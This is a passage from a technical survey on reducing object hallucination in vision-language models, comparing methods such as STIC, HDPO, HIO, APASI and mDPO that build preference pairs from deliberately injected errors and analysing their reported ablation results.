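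The preferred answers can be just as unlike the model's own output. *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) found that GPT-4V's corrections were far from the trained model's own distribution, while the model's corrections of its own answers were close to it. This is less of a problem for POVID because LLaVA had already trained on the preferred answers. More recent work still uses DPO but builds the pairs differently. For example, *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026) uses visual cues and synthetic images to build the pairs, then trains on the original image alone.

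## Hallucinations drawn out of the model itself: HDPO and HIO

Most of POVID's gain came from errors that GPT-4V wrote. Three other methods from 2024 make the model produce its own errors. STIC and HDPO use those errors as rejected answers in DPO. HIO trains a second model to prefer them and subtracts that model's predictions when the main model answers.

### STIC: bad prompts and damaged images

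*Enhancing Large Vision Language Models with Self-Training on Image Comprehension* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced STIC, in which the model writes both descriptions in every training pair. For each of 6,000 unlabeled COCO photographs, the model writes the preferred description in response to a prompt that leads it through the image step by step. It writes about half of the rejected descriptions from a copy of the image with low resolution or distorted colors, and the rest in response to a prompt that asks for objects that would logically belong in the scene.

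Nobody checks the descriptions, so some pairs are of little use for training the model about hallucination. In one example, distorted colors led to a description of a skier's blue and yellow jacket as purple, which is a useful error. The description of a low-resolution copy of the photo still had the colors right and was only vaguer about the sport. STIC also adds the term $-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v,x)$ to the DPO loss, which discourages the model from making the preferred answer less probable.

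After a second stage of training on instruction data that included the model's own descriptions, LLaVA-1.6-7B's average over seven general benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 58.7. The rejected descriptions contributed to this gain. When the first stage used only the preferred descriptions, as ordinary supervised targets, the ScienceQA score was 71.8 instead of 75.3. The seven benchmarks didn't include CHAIR or POPE, and the main experiments didn't compare bad prompts with damaged images.

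### HDPO: three ways to provoke an error

*Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Model via Hallucination-targeted Direct Preference Optimization* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) compares kinds of error. Its method, HDPO, uses a separate set of rejected answers for each of three suspected causes of hallucination: poor use of the image, long answers, and text that conflicts with the image.

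For the first cause, Fu and colleagues weakened the visual information. After the second layer of the language model, they kept only the 500 visual tokens that received the least attention from the latest text token. LLaVA-1.5 therefore had to describe the image without the 76 tokens it was relying on most. They made 10,000 pairs this way. GPT-4o-mini adjusted the length of many preferred answers to match the rejected ones, so that the model wouldn't just learn to prefer a certain length.

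For long answers, HDPO takes 6,000 correct descriptions of more than 300 tokens, removes the last two sentences of each and has LLaVA-1.5 continue. Each continuation starts with a phrase such as "In addition" or "Moreover", because the model otherwise tends to finish quickly. HDPO repeats the continuation three times. The correct description and the model's version share their opening, so the training signal falls on the end, where errors are most common.

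For the third cause, GPT-4o-mini changed details such as the number, position or color of objects in 6,000 correct descriptions. Fu and colleagues put each false description before the question and used the model's misled answer as the rejected one. The false description stays there during training. These pairs therefore combine the kind of input corruption used in PerturboLLaVA with a rejected answer.

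Training on all 22,000 pairs lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-s from 51.2 to 16.6, and the 13-billion-parameter version's from 48.0 to 15.4. The smaller model's coverage on AMBER fell only from 51.8 to 50.2 per cent, so its improvement didn't come from describing much less of the image.

### What each kind of error contributed

The table combines two experiments on the smaller model. In one, Fu and colleagues removed one kind of pair at a time. In the other, they compared weakened visual information with ordinary image noise. The last column shows the F1 score on AMBER's yes-or-no questions.

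| Rejected answers from | Pairs | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | AMBER F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 51.2 | 14.2 | 74.5 |
| Conflicting text | 6,000 | 51.2 | 15.1 | 78.1 |
| Weakened visual information | 6,000 | 48.2 | 13.7 | 80.2 |
| Image noise | 6,000 | 62.8 | 18.4 | 78.1 |
| Conflicting text and long continuations | 12,000 | 28.4 | 7.5 | 78.9 |
| All three kinds | 22,000 | 16.6 | 5.1 | 84.1 |

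Long continuations seem to matter most for captions. Adding them lowered CHAIR-s by 22.8 points but raised the yes-or-no score by only 0.8. Weakened visual information raised the yes-or-no score more, by 5.7 points alone and by 5.2 when added to the other two kinds. Conflicting text helped with yes-or-no questions but not with captions.

Each step of the ablation also added data, and Fu and colleagues found that adding pairs in the same proportions improves the results too. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the large drop in CHAIR-s from long continuations, since 6,000 pairs of either of the other two kinds barely changed it. But no run used long continuations alone, so they may work this well only when combined with the conflicting text.

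It is also unclear whether training on the different kinds of error together helps more than the sum of their separate effects. Pairs made with weakened visual information lowered CHAIR-s by 3.0 points alone and by 11.8 when added last, but the final mixture used 10,000 of these pairs instead of 6,000. The extra 4,000 had different images and took their preferred answers from HA-DPO, an earlier method that pairs a model's own errors with corrected descriptions. HA-DPO reached a CHAIR-s of 37.2 by itself, so the extra pairs could account for much of the difference.

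The result for image noise shows the risk of choosing a corruption for its simplicity. Training against answers produced under strong noise (800 steps) made captions worse than no training at all. Coverage rose from 51.8 to 58.7 per cent, so the model had learned to mention more objects, both real and invented. Weakening the visual information raised coverage almost as much, to 57.3 per cent, without the extra errors.

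### Whether the error has to match the failure

If the match between training data and test conditions matters, training on long continuations should help most with long answers, and training on conflicting text should help most when the input contains such text. Fu and colleagues tested both conditions on AMBER, but only with the model trained on all three kinds of data.

| Request | Answers with an absent object | Coverage |
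|---|---|---|
| Ordinary description | 35.1 → 15.8 | 51.8 → 50.2 |
| "Answer in 800 words" | 45.1 → 21.4 | 54.4 → 54.7 |
| After conflicting text | 85.1 → 52.0 | 36.3 → 49.5 |

HDPO removed 55 per cent of the hallucinated answers for ordinary requests and 53 per cent for requests for long answers, so it gave no special advantage there. This is weak evidence against matching, because ordinary descriptions are already fairly long and the model may not have written much more when asked for 800 words.

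The case for HDPO is stronger with conflicting text. HA-DPO lowered the share of ordinary descriptions that mentioned an absent object from 35.1 to 29.9 per cent, but after conflicting text its share was 86.1 per cent, slightly worse than the untrained model's, so ordinary preference training evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to misleading text. In the same test, 39.1 per cent of the objects the untrained model mentioned were absent. Bootstrapped Preference Optimization lowered that to 22.3 per cent, even though its training contained no conflicting text, and HDPO lowered it to 14.3 per cent. The test had only 200 questions, and Fu and colleagues wrote its misleading text by the same procedure as HDPO's training data, which favors HDPO.

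PerturboLLaVA trained with misleading text and improved ordinary captions written without it, whereas HDPO's conflicting pairs left CHAIR-s unchanged. PerturboLLaVA used 160,000 examples and a supervised loss, so the difference may come from the scale or the objective. The HDPO results support using several kinds of error, but they only weakly support matching each kind to a particular failure. A proper test would train a separate model on each kind, with equal numbers of pairs, and compare the models under all three conditions.

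### Visual contrastive decoding

A model's hallucinations can also be useful while it is answering. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run the model on the image $v$ and on a noisy copy $v'$, and combine the two sets of scores:

$$\ell_{\text{VCD}}(y_t)=(1+\alpha)\,\ell(y_t\mid v,x,y_{<t})-\alpha\,\ell(y_t\mid v',x,y_{<t})$$

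Here $\ell$ is a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability, and $\alpha$ is normally 1. When Leng and colleagues added noise to a photograph of a black banana, "black" became less probable and "yellow" and "green" became more probable. Subtracting the noisy scores should therefore lower the scores of words that come from the language prior.

The model also predicts correct words from the noisy image, including those that follow from ordinary grammar, and subtraction penalises these too. Leng and colleagues therefore allow only tokens whose probability on the clean image is at least a tenth of the top token's.

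Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Alleviating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Hallucination-Induced Optimization*, argued that noise over the whole image is too imprecise, because it doesn't reliably raise the particular words that the model is about to hallucinate. They illustrate this with an image where "people" is correct and "table" and "fork" are not. The following scores are invented to show the problem:

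| Word | Clean image | Noisy image | After subtraction, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 4.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| table | 5.0 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| fork | 4.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |

Subtraction removes "table", the original error, but now "fork" wins. For the correct word $j$ to beat a hallucinated word $i$, the scores $\hat\ell$ that are subtracted must satisfy

$$\hat\ell_i-\hat\ell_j>\frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha}\,(\ell_i-\ell_j)$$

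With $\alpha=1$, the gap in favor of the error must be more than twice as large as in the original scores. The gap for "table" grows from 1.0 to 2.5, which is enough, but the gap for "fork" shrinks from 0.5 to zero. Lyu and colleagues use a version of this condition summed over all hallucinated words. They acknowledge that it is necessary but not sufficient. A very large gap for "table" could satisfy the sum even if "fork" still scored higher than the correct word.

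### HIO: a second model that prefers hallucinations

Hallucination-Induced Optimization, or HIO, replaces the noisy image with a second model trained to hallucinate, which Lyu and colleagues call the "Evil" model. They start from a copy of the main model and reverse the roles in DPO:

$$\mathcal L=-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_{l,i})-\Delta(y_w)]\big)$$

Here $\Delta(y)$ is an answer's log-probability minus its log-probability under the reference model. The loss falls as $\Delta$ rises for the hallucinated answers $y_{l,i}$ relative to the correct answer $y_w$, which comes from RLHF-V's human corrections. At each corrected passage, the method also takes several words to which the model assigns high probability and completes the sentence from each, giving $k$ hallucinated answers instead of one. Some of these words may be correct, and Lyu and colleagues rely on the human corrections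 to offset such mistakes.

A final term in the loss directly pushes the logits of hallucinated words above the correct word's, because changing an answer's overall probability doesn't guarantee the gap that subtraction needs. When the main model answers, the second model's scores replace the noisy-image scores in the contrastive formula.

On 500 COCO images, HIO did much better than the decoding methods that need no training:

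| | Caption length | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 100.6 | 50.0 | 15.4 | 77.1 |
| Visual contrastive decoding | 100.4 | 48.6 | 14.9 | 77.3 |
| OPERA | 98.6 | 47.8 | 14.6 | 76.8 |
| HIO | 110.3 | 41.4 | 10.5 | 77.4 |

HIO's captions were the longest of the four, so short captions can't explain the result. In an ablation, the reversed preference alone lowered CHAIR-s from 33.4 to 18.6. Using several hallucinated answers lowered it to 14.2, and the extra term on the logits lowered it to 11.2. The ablation's baseline is much lower than the main experiment's, and Lyu and colleagues don't explain why, so only the order of the contributions is informative.

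HIO has to make a second prediction for every token. Lyu and colleagues list the extra computation as a limitation but don't measure it. *ClearSight* (2025) found that visual contrastive decoding takes almost twice as long as ordinary decoding, and HIO should be similar. HIO also has to keep the second model's changed weights in memory. HDPO needs neither the second prediction nor the extra weights, since its training changes the main model.

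Later methods also learn what to subtract during decoding. *Decoupling Contrastive Decoding* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trains only a second connector on hallucinated answers and shares the language model. With RLHF-V's data, this preserved general ability better than DPO did. But the share of hallucinated answers on MMHal stayed at 70 per cent, the same as without training, while DPO lowered it to 65. *CRoPS* (2026) subtracts several hallucinating models because one may not capture every source of error. HDPO uses three kinds of training pairs for a similar reason.

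### Doubts about contrastive decoding

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) argued that contrastive decoding's improvements on POPE are misleading. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) extended the criticism to captions. Leng and colleagues had compared their method, visual contrastive decoding, with direct sampling, which picks words at random according to their probabilities. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable word, is a harder baseline. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, CHAIR-s was 57.4 with sampling, 57.2 with visual contrastive decoding and 50.0 with greedy decoding. Replacing the contrastive adjustment with random numbers of similar size gave 51.4.

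Bendre and colleagues also looked at yes-or-no questions where the model wrongly answered "yes". Visual contrastive decoding pushed 96.5 per cent of these answers further towards "yes". The model could still largely tell from the noisy image whether the object was there, so the subtraction cancelled much of that information.

On POPE's COCO questions, HIO's accuracy averages 87.6 per cent over the three subsets, compared with 81.4 for direct sampling. Bendre and colleagues didn't test HIO, but on the same benchmark they got 85.5 with greedy decoding, and 86.9 by adding the best single constant to every question's score. Most of HIO's gain on POPE could therefore come from its weak baseline and a shift in how readily the model says "yes".

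The caption results are more convincing. The baseline's CHAIR-s of 50.0 in HIO's main test equals the score Bendre and colleagues found with greedy decoding, so switching to greedy decoding probably doesn't explain the fall to 41.4. Training the second model to prefer the wrong word should also prevent some of the cancellation they found with noisy images, although neither study measured this.

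## How much error to inject: APASI

In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Self-Injecting Hallucinations* (2025), Lu, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of a rejected answer is false. HDPO and HIO had compared only ways of provoking errors, and PerturboLLaVA's experiments had varied only how strongly text in the input misleads the model. Lu and Zhang's method, APASI (Autonomous Preference Alignment via Self-Injection), replaces some of the sentences in a model's own caption with hallucinated ones and uses the result as the rejected answer in DPO. The share of sentences it replaces is called the injection rate.

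The preferred caption is the model's original one, including any hallucinations. The rejected caption only has to contain more errors than the preferred one, so APASI needs neither a correct description nor an outside model such as GPT-4V.

### How APASI builds a pair

Lu and colleagues designed the errors to resemble those of LLaVA-1.5-7B, their main test model. They found that 98 per cent of the objects it hallucinated co-occur with objects it named correctly, and 68 per cent were among the five that do so most often. The model also hallucinated more towards the end of its captions. Deleting the first sentence of each caption lowered CHAIR-s only from 51.0 to 49.8, while deleting the fifth lowered it to 37.0.

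APASI builds a rejected caption as follows.

1. The model describes every image in the dataset. A program finds the objects in each caption, treating synonyms as one object, and records in a graph how often each pair of objects appears in the same caption.
2. For a caption with $L$ sentences and an injection rate $\rho$, the program selects $\rho L$ sentences, rounded to a whole number. It never selects the first sentence, and it draws sentence $k$ with the weight
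$$w_k = 1+\frac{k-1}{L}$$
3. For each selected sentence, the graph supplies an object that often appears with those in the rest of the caption but that the caption doesn't mention.
4. A template turns the object into the opening of a new sentence, such as "There is a table". The model completes the sentence from the request and the preceding text, without the image.

In a five-sentence caption, the weights for the second to fifth sentences are 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8. If only one sentence is replaced, their chances of selection are 20, 23, 27 and 30 per cent, a mild preference for later sentences.

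In one example, a man stands in a courtyard with a kite. The rejected caption replaces the original's second sentence, which says that he seems to be enjoying his time outdoors, with "There is a table nearby, possibly for holding the kite or other items." The other sentences are the same in both captions, so the training signal begins at the sentence about the table.

APASI checks that the object is absent from the caption but not from the image, so some of its "errors" may be true, as with Vicuna's. Lu and colleagues don't estimate how often this happens. Choosing likely objects should make it more common, since they are more likely to be in the image.

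### Results for six injection rates

The main experiments used about 23,000 images from LLaVA's instruction data, without the reference answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions of these images averaged 5.5 sentences, which gives the second column of the table.

| Injection rate | Rate × 5.5 sentences | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | CHAIR on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 51.0 | 13.7 | 7.8 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 49.2 | 15.3 | 8.7 |
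| 0.2 | 1.10 | 38.1 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.65 | 38.1 | 10.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.4 | 2.20 | 42.4 | 11.2 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 41.3 | 10.9 | 6.2 |
| 0.6 | 3.30 | 46.4 | 12.3 | 6.4 |

The best injection rate is 0.2, or one false sentence in a typical caption. Replacing more sentences reduces the benefit, though not steadily. On AMBER, the difference between 0.2 and 0.6 is only 0.4 points. Lu and colleagues don't report repeated runs, so the order of the middle rates means little.

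The result for 0.1 mostly reflects rounding rather than errors that were too small. At this rate, the number of sentences to replace rounds to zero for about half of the captions. Lu and colleagues write in one appendix that they discard such samples and in another that the samples make the pairs invalid. Either way, only about half of the pairs could train the model, because two identical answers give no training signal. Most of the captions that did change contained one false sentence, as at 0.2.

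Having fewer useful pairs doesn't fully explain the poor score at a rate of 0.1. A separate run with only 6,000 pairs at a rate of 0.2 reached a better CHAIR-s, 46.0 compared with 49.2. The captions that remained at 0.1 were also the longer ones, which may have mattered. APASI's standard procedure can't inject an error smaller than one sentence, so we can't tell from the table whether a single false phrase would work better.

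### Why easy pairs stop teaching

Lu and colleagues attribute the decline above 0.2 to the pairs becoming easier, since a caption with three false sentences is easier to tell from the original than a caption with one. In the 1,000 samples they examined, the model gave the rejected captions higher probabilities at lower injection rates, which made them harder to distinguish from the preferred ones.

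The gradient of the DPO loss shows why easy pairs might teach less. *Direct Preference Optimization* derives it, and for one pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L=-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v,x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid v,x)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the margin, the quantity inside the bracket of the DPO loss. It measures how far training has moved the preferred answer ahead of the rejected one, compared with the reference model. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ weights the pair. For example, the weight is 0.50 at a margin of 0, 0.12 at 2 and 0.02 at 4, though these margins don't come from APASI's experiments.

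Every pair starts with the same weight, but an easy pair's weight should fall sooner because a small change in the model is enough to separate the answers. The number of false sentences matters because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. If training has so far added 1 to the margin for every false sentence, a pair with one false sentence has a weight of 0.27, and a pair with three has a weight of 0.05.

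All the false sentences in an answer also share that weight, as the two rejected answers do in POVID's published loss. Once the model has learned to reject an obvious error, a more plausible one in the same answer may have little influence.

Qiu and Ning, who also worked on NoisyGRPO, tested the role of difficulty more directly with colleagues in *DA-DPO* (2026). They used the pairs from Bootstrapped Preference Optimization, whose rejected answers come from weakened images and from errors written by a language model. They estimated each pair's difficulty in two ways, by the gap between the two answers' CLIP similarity to the image and by the gap between their log-probabilities under LLaVA-1.5. A small gap means a hard pair. They trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with ordinary DPO on each quarter of the data separately. Before DPO, the model's CHAIR-s was 54.7.

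| Quarter of the data | CHAIR-s, sorted by CLIP | CHAIR-s, sorted by LLaVA-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 41.3 | 46.7 |
| Second | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Third | 51.0 | 48.3 |
| Easiest | 52.7 | 46.3 |

The easy pairs barely helped when CLIP was used to sort them. The easiest quarter did about as well as the hardest when the pairs were sorted by LLaVA-1.5's own probabilities, which are closer to the measure that Lu and colleagues used. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the hardest quarter contains faulty pairs, such as those whose "rejected" answer is correct. APASI creates the same kind of faulty pair whenever the object it adds really is in the image.

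Discarding easy pairs is also an unreliable remedy. Ordinary DPO on all the data gave a CHAIR-s of 43.3. Removing the easiest 10 and 25 per cent lowered it to 39.0 and 38.3 respectively, but removing half gave 42.7.

*DA-DPO* instead multiplies $\beta$ by a factor between 1 and 2 that is larger for easier pairs. If $m$ is the margin with the ordinary $\beta$, a pair with factor $c$ has a gradient weight proportional to $c\,\sigma(-cm)$. The easiest pairs therefore start with up to twice the weight of the hardest, but fall below them once $m$ passes about 0.9. With this change, 28.0 per cent of answers on AMBER mentioned an object that was not in the image, compared with 35.7 per cent with ordinary DPO. Coverage was almost the same (57.4 and 58.4 per cent).

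### The kind of error matters as much as the amount

Lu and colleagues also changed the content of the error while keeping the injection rate at 0.2.

| What the rejected caption contains | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | CHAIR on AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.0 | 13.7 | 7.8 |
| Sentence about a likely absent object (APASI) | 38.1 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| Sentence about a random absent object | 44.4 | 12.2 | 7.0 |
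| Likely absent object swapped in as a single word | 49.6 | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| Sentence written without a guiding object | 66.7 | 21.0 | 11.3 |

A random object is usually out of place, so the model would seldom have mentioned it and gains less from learning to avoid it. Swapping in a single word had almost no effect, even though the word came from the same graph. This is the smallest edit in the table, but it makes an easy pair because it produces absurdities like the man "holding cars". A pair's difficulty therefore depends on how plausible the error is in context, and the number of changed words or sentences can be a misleading measure of it.

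Training without a guiding object made the model worse than no training at all. The model still wrote the new sentence without seeing the image, but the sentence was not guaranteed to be false. For the photograph of the man, it wrote that the kite was flying high in the sky, which Lu and colleagues describe as correct. The rejected caption then contains no added error, so the pair is invalid.

Invalid pairs could have just wasted the training, so they don't fully explain why CHAIR-s rose from 51.0 to 66.7. A plausible explanation is that a model without the image tends to elaborate on objects it has already mentioned, like the kite. The original sentence is more likely to introduce new objects, some of them hallucinated. Training the model to prefer the original would then teach it to mention more objects, whether or not they are in the image. Coverage scores could confirm this, but the ablation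 doesn't include them.

APASI's choice of objects also depends on the vocabulary it uses to recognise them. Replacing the original list with a newer, more detailed one lowered CHAIR-s from 38.1 to 31.7, although CHAIR-i fell only from 9.2 to 8.7. The preference for later sentences made much less difference, as CHAIR-s rose only to 39.7 when every sentence after the first was equally likely to be chosen. CHAIR-s stayed at 38.1 when LLaVA's reference answers replaced the model's own captions as the preferred ones, so hallucinations in the model's captions did no measurable harm.

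*DetailVerifyBench* (2026), a benchmark for locating hallucinations in long captions, found that errors written without the image are often physically implausible or easy to spot from the text alone. Its pipeline therefore gives each altered caption to a second language model that isn't given the image, and revises the errors if that model can find them. APASI has no such check, and its pairs contain another clue in the text, because every injected sentence begins with one of 21 templates. DPO could partly teach the model to avoid openings like "In the background, there is a", whatever the image shows.

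One measurement suggests that APASI does more than that. Lu and colleagues compared the model's next-word probabilities with the image, $p$, and without it, $q$, using the Hellinger distance

$$H(p,q)=\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\big(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\big)^2}$$

The distance is 0 if the image makes no difference and 1 if the two distributions don't overlap. On descriptions of 1,000 COCO images, the average distance was larger after training, so the image had more influence on the model's words. The distance doesn't measure whether that influence made the words more accurate.

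### From easy pairs to hard ones

A high injection rate could still be useful early in training, when the model can't yet separate subtle errors from correct text. Lu and colleagues therefore tested a curriculum that moves from easy examples to hard ones over three rounds, with injection rates of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. In each round, the latest version of the model writes new captions and errors.

The curriculum lowered CHAIR-s to 31.7, compared with 38.1 after a single round at 0.2, but it also involved three times as much training. To separate the two effects, Lu and colleagues ran three controls, with the rate rising from 0.2 to 0.6, fixed at 0.6 or fixed at 0.2. They compared these with the curriculum only on MM-Vet, a test of general ability. The curriculum's falling rate gave the smoothest improvement and the best final score, 34.4, which was 3.6 per cent above its score after the first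 round (about 1.2 points, if the gain is relative). Without CHAIR scores for the controls, it is unclear whether the order reduced hallucination or whether three rounds at 0.2 would have done as well.

Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs*, did measure hallucination. Their 21,000 pairs come from human corrections and from pairs of similar images, so they contain both naturally occurring errors and deliberate contrasts. They sorted the pairs into easy, medium and hard sets, partly by the model's own uncertainty. Training LLaVA-1.6-7B from easy to hard lowered its hallucination score, CHAIR-s, from 12.0 to 7.0. Training in the reverse order lowered it to 10.0 after the hard set, but it rose to 11.3 after the medium set and 12.3 after the easy set, which erased the benefit.

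Sorting helped only when Li and colleagues also replaced the reference model with the latest version after each set. With these updates, CHAIR-s was 7.0 for sorted data and 9.0 for unsorted data. Without them, it was 9.7 for sorted data and still 9.0 for unsorted data. An update returns every margin to zero, so pairs regain their full weight at the start of the next set. But the test had only 300 images, so the difference between 7.0 and 9.0 is six captions.

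The strongest evidence for a curriculum comes from a text-only study. In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to decide whether an answer contains a hallucination. They used DPO on 17,000 pairs, with deliberately deceptive answers from MedHallu (medical questions) and HaluEval (general questions). MiniCheck, a fact-checking model, gave each false answer a score estimating how well the source text supported it. False answers that seem better supported are harder to detect, so training went from low scores to high ones and left out answers below 0.25.

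| Model and order | F1 on MedHallu | F1 on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, random | 52.8 | 44.6 |
| 1 billion, easy to hard | 66.4 | 61.1 |
| 3 billion, random | 69.4 | 63.1 |
| 3 billion, easy to hard | 75.9 | 75.3 |

The smaller model's gain is less impressive than it looks. Its accuracy on MedHallu was only 52.7 per cent, and its precision and F1 imply that it flagged about 95 per cent of the hallucinated answers. A detector can get a similar F1 by labelling nearly every answer a hallucination, just as a model can on POPE by always answering "yes". The larger model's improvement is more convincing because its accuracy reached 78.2 per cent.

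In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit and colleagues also varied which false answers they included. For the larger model, the average F1 over the two datasets was 75.6 with their usual selection and 74.3 when they put back the easiest answers. Leaving out the hardest ones, with scores above 0.75, lowered it to 71.2, so including hard examples helped more than removing easy ones. This agrees with APASI's results at different injection rates, but the two studies define difficulty differently. Pandit and colleagues define it as the plausibility of a single false answer, whereas APASI's curriculum changes the number of false sentences. APASI's own comparison of error types suggests that plausibility would be worth testing as the basis for its curriculum too.

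Recognising an error in an answer the model is given is also a different task from describing an image without inventing anything. The text-only study doesn't show that a curriculum helps a model avoid producing errors itself.

### More data and newer models

Lu and colleagues enlarged the dataset to 130,000 pairs by adding images from Visual Genome. This required no annotation because the model writes both captions.

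| LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i | POPE | MMBench | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.0 | 13.7 | 85.9 | 62.3 | 30.5 |
| 6,000 pairs | 46.0 | 12.9 | – | – | 31.7 |
| 23,000 pairs | 38.1 | 9.2 | 85.6 | 66.7 | 33.5 |
| 23,000 pairs, curriculum | 31.7 | 7.2 | 85.0 | 65.6 | 34.4 |
| 130,000 pairs | 23.2 | 5.1 | 85.0 | 67.2 | 32.2 |
| 23,000 pairs and POVID's 17,000 | 34.9 | 8.3 | – | – | 34.1 |

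The amount of data affected CHAIR-s more than the injection rate did, which makes the last row hard to interpret. Adding POVID's pairs, whose errors came from GPT-4V, lowered CHAIR-s by 3.2 points, but adding more of APASI's own pairs might have done the same. If CHAIR-s falls linearly with the logarithm of the number of pairs between 23,000 and 130,000, it would be about 33 at 40,000 pairs. The mixture's 34.9 is no better than that, so there is no sign that GPT-4V's errors added anything APASI's lacked.

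Shorter captions could explain part of these gains. Deleting the fifth sentence from the untrained model's captions gave a CHAIR-s of 37.0, slightly better than the 38.1 from training on 23,000 pairs. A model that had learned to avoid sentences like APASI's templates would list fewer objects near the end of a caption, where most errors are. Lu and colleagues don't report caption length or coverage. However, the model's score for detailed descriptions on LLaVA-Bench rose from 56.6 to 60.7, which would be surprising if its captions had only lost content.

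The gains did not extend to POPE, where all three trained models in the table scored slightly below the untrained one. Lu and colleagues point out that APASI trains only on descriptions. When they asked the models to describe the image before answering, the trained models scored between 87.0 and 87.4, but the untrained model also rose to 86.9. The F1 on AMBER's yes-or-no questions rose from 74.7 to 86.1 after training on 23,000 pairs. AMBER treats "no" as the positive class, so answering "no" more often could raise that score while lowering POPE's. Qiu and colleagues also saw POPE fall, from 85.8 to 84.3, and AMBER's F1 rise, from 74.7 to 83.9, after ordinary DPO.

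APASI also worked on Qwen2-VL-7B, which has a different architecture. The model wrote its own captions and errors for the same images, and its CHAIR-s fell from 44.4 to 23.8, while its MM-Vet score rose from 62.0 to 63.7. For LLaVA-1.6-7B, CHAIR-s fell from 38.1 to 28.8. Lu and colleagues tested the injection rate only on LLaVA-1.5-7B, so 0.2 may not be the best rate for either of these models, especially if their captions have more sentences.

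They lacked the computing resources to train models larger than 7 billion parameters. Related methods give mixed evidence on whether the results would carry over to larger models. With Li and colleagues' curriculum, the CHAIR-s of the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 fell from 49.3 to 23.3. But when Qiu and colleagues trained the same model with ordinary DPO on injected errors, the share of its AMBER descriptions that mentioned an absent object rose from 33.9 to 45.7 per cent. Its coverage also rose, from 52.4 to 61.9 per cent, so it had learned to describe more of each image.

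## Images with an object hidden or removed: LPOI and HII-DPO

APASI makes a caption false by adding a sentence about an absent object. Hiding an object in the image and keeping the caption produces the same kind of mismatch. If a black box covers the kite in the courtyard photograph, the image no longer supports "a man holds a kite." Editing the image also addresses a weakness of ordinary DPO, which can succeed without using the image.

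### Preference training that ignores the image

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, split a model's preference for one answer over another into two parts:

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid v,x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid v,x)}=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}+\big[\ell(v,y_w)-\ell(v,y_l)\big],\qquad \ell(v,y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid v,x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}$$

The first part is the preference the model would have from the text alone, and the bracketed part is what the image adds. The DPO loss falls when their sum grows, whichever part causes the increase. A model can therefore lower the loss by learning which kinds of wording are usually preferred.

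Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MDPO*, tested this by training Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision-language model, on 10,000 preference pairs with and without the images. The version trained without images scored about the same on MMHal as the one trained with them, or slightly better. This is one small model on one benchmark, but it suggests that the model learned mostly text preferences from the pairs.

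Their remedy, mDPO, adds a comparison in which only the image changes. The preferred answer $y_w$ appears once with the intact image $v$ and once with a damaged copy $v^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta(y_w\mid v)-\beta\,\Delta(y_w\mid v^-)\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is again the answer's log-probability minus its log-probability under the reference model, given the image after the bar. The text-only part is the same on both sides and cancels, so the model can lower this loss only by responding to the difference between the images. mDPO also keeps the ordinary DPO loss and adds an "anchor" term that penalises the model if it gives the preferred answer a lower probability than the reference model does.

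With mDPO, Bunny's CHAIR-s on Object HalBench fell from 43.0 to 27.0 per cent, while ordinary DPO left it at 44.3. Bunny's coverage on AMBER also fell, from 75.6 to 67.4 per cent, so part of the gain came from less complete descriptions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR-s fell from 54.7 to 35.7 per cent without a loss of coverage, which rose slightly from 51.8 to 52.4 per cent.

Wang and colleagues also varied the damaged image, using Bunny:

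| Damaged image | MMHal | CHAIR-s | CHAIR-i |
|---|---|---|---|
| No image comparison | 2.36 | 40.3 | 7.1 |
| Unrelated image | 2.81 | 40.7 | 6.6 |
| Crop, 0–20% | 2.96 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| Crop, 20–50% | 2.92 | 33.7 | 5.4 |
| Mild standard distortions | 2.82 | 32.3 | 5.9 |

Wang and colleagues describe the best crop as containing too little visual information, which suggests that it keeps less than a fifth of the picture. An unrelated image is easy to tell apart from the original, and using one did not improve CHAIR-s. A mildly distorted image can be too hard to tell apart, because the answer may still be true of it.

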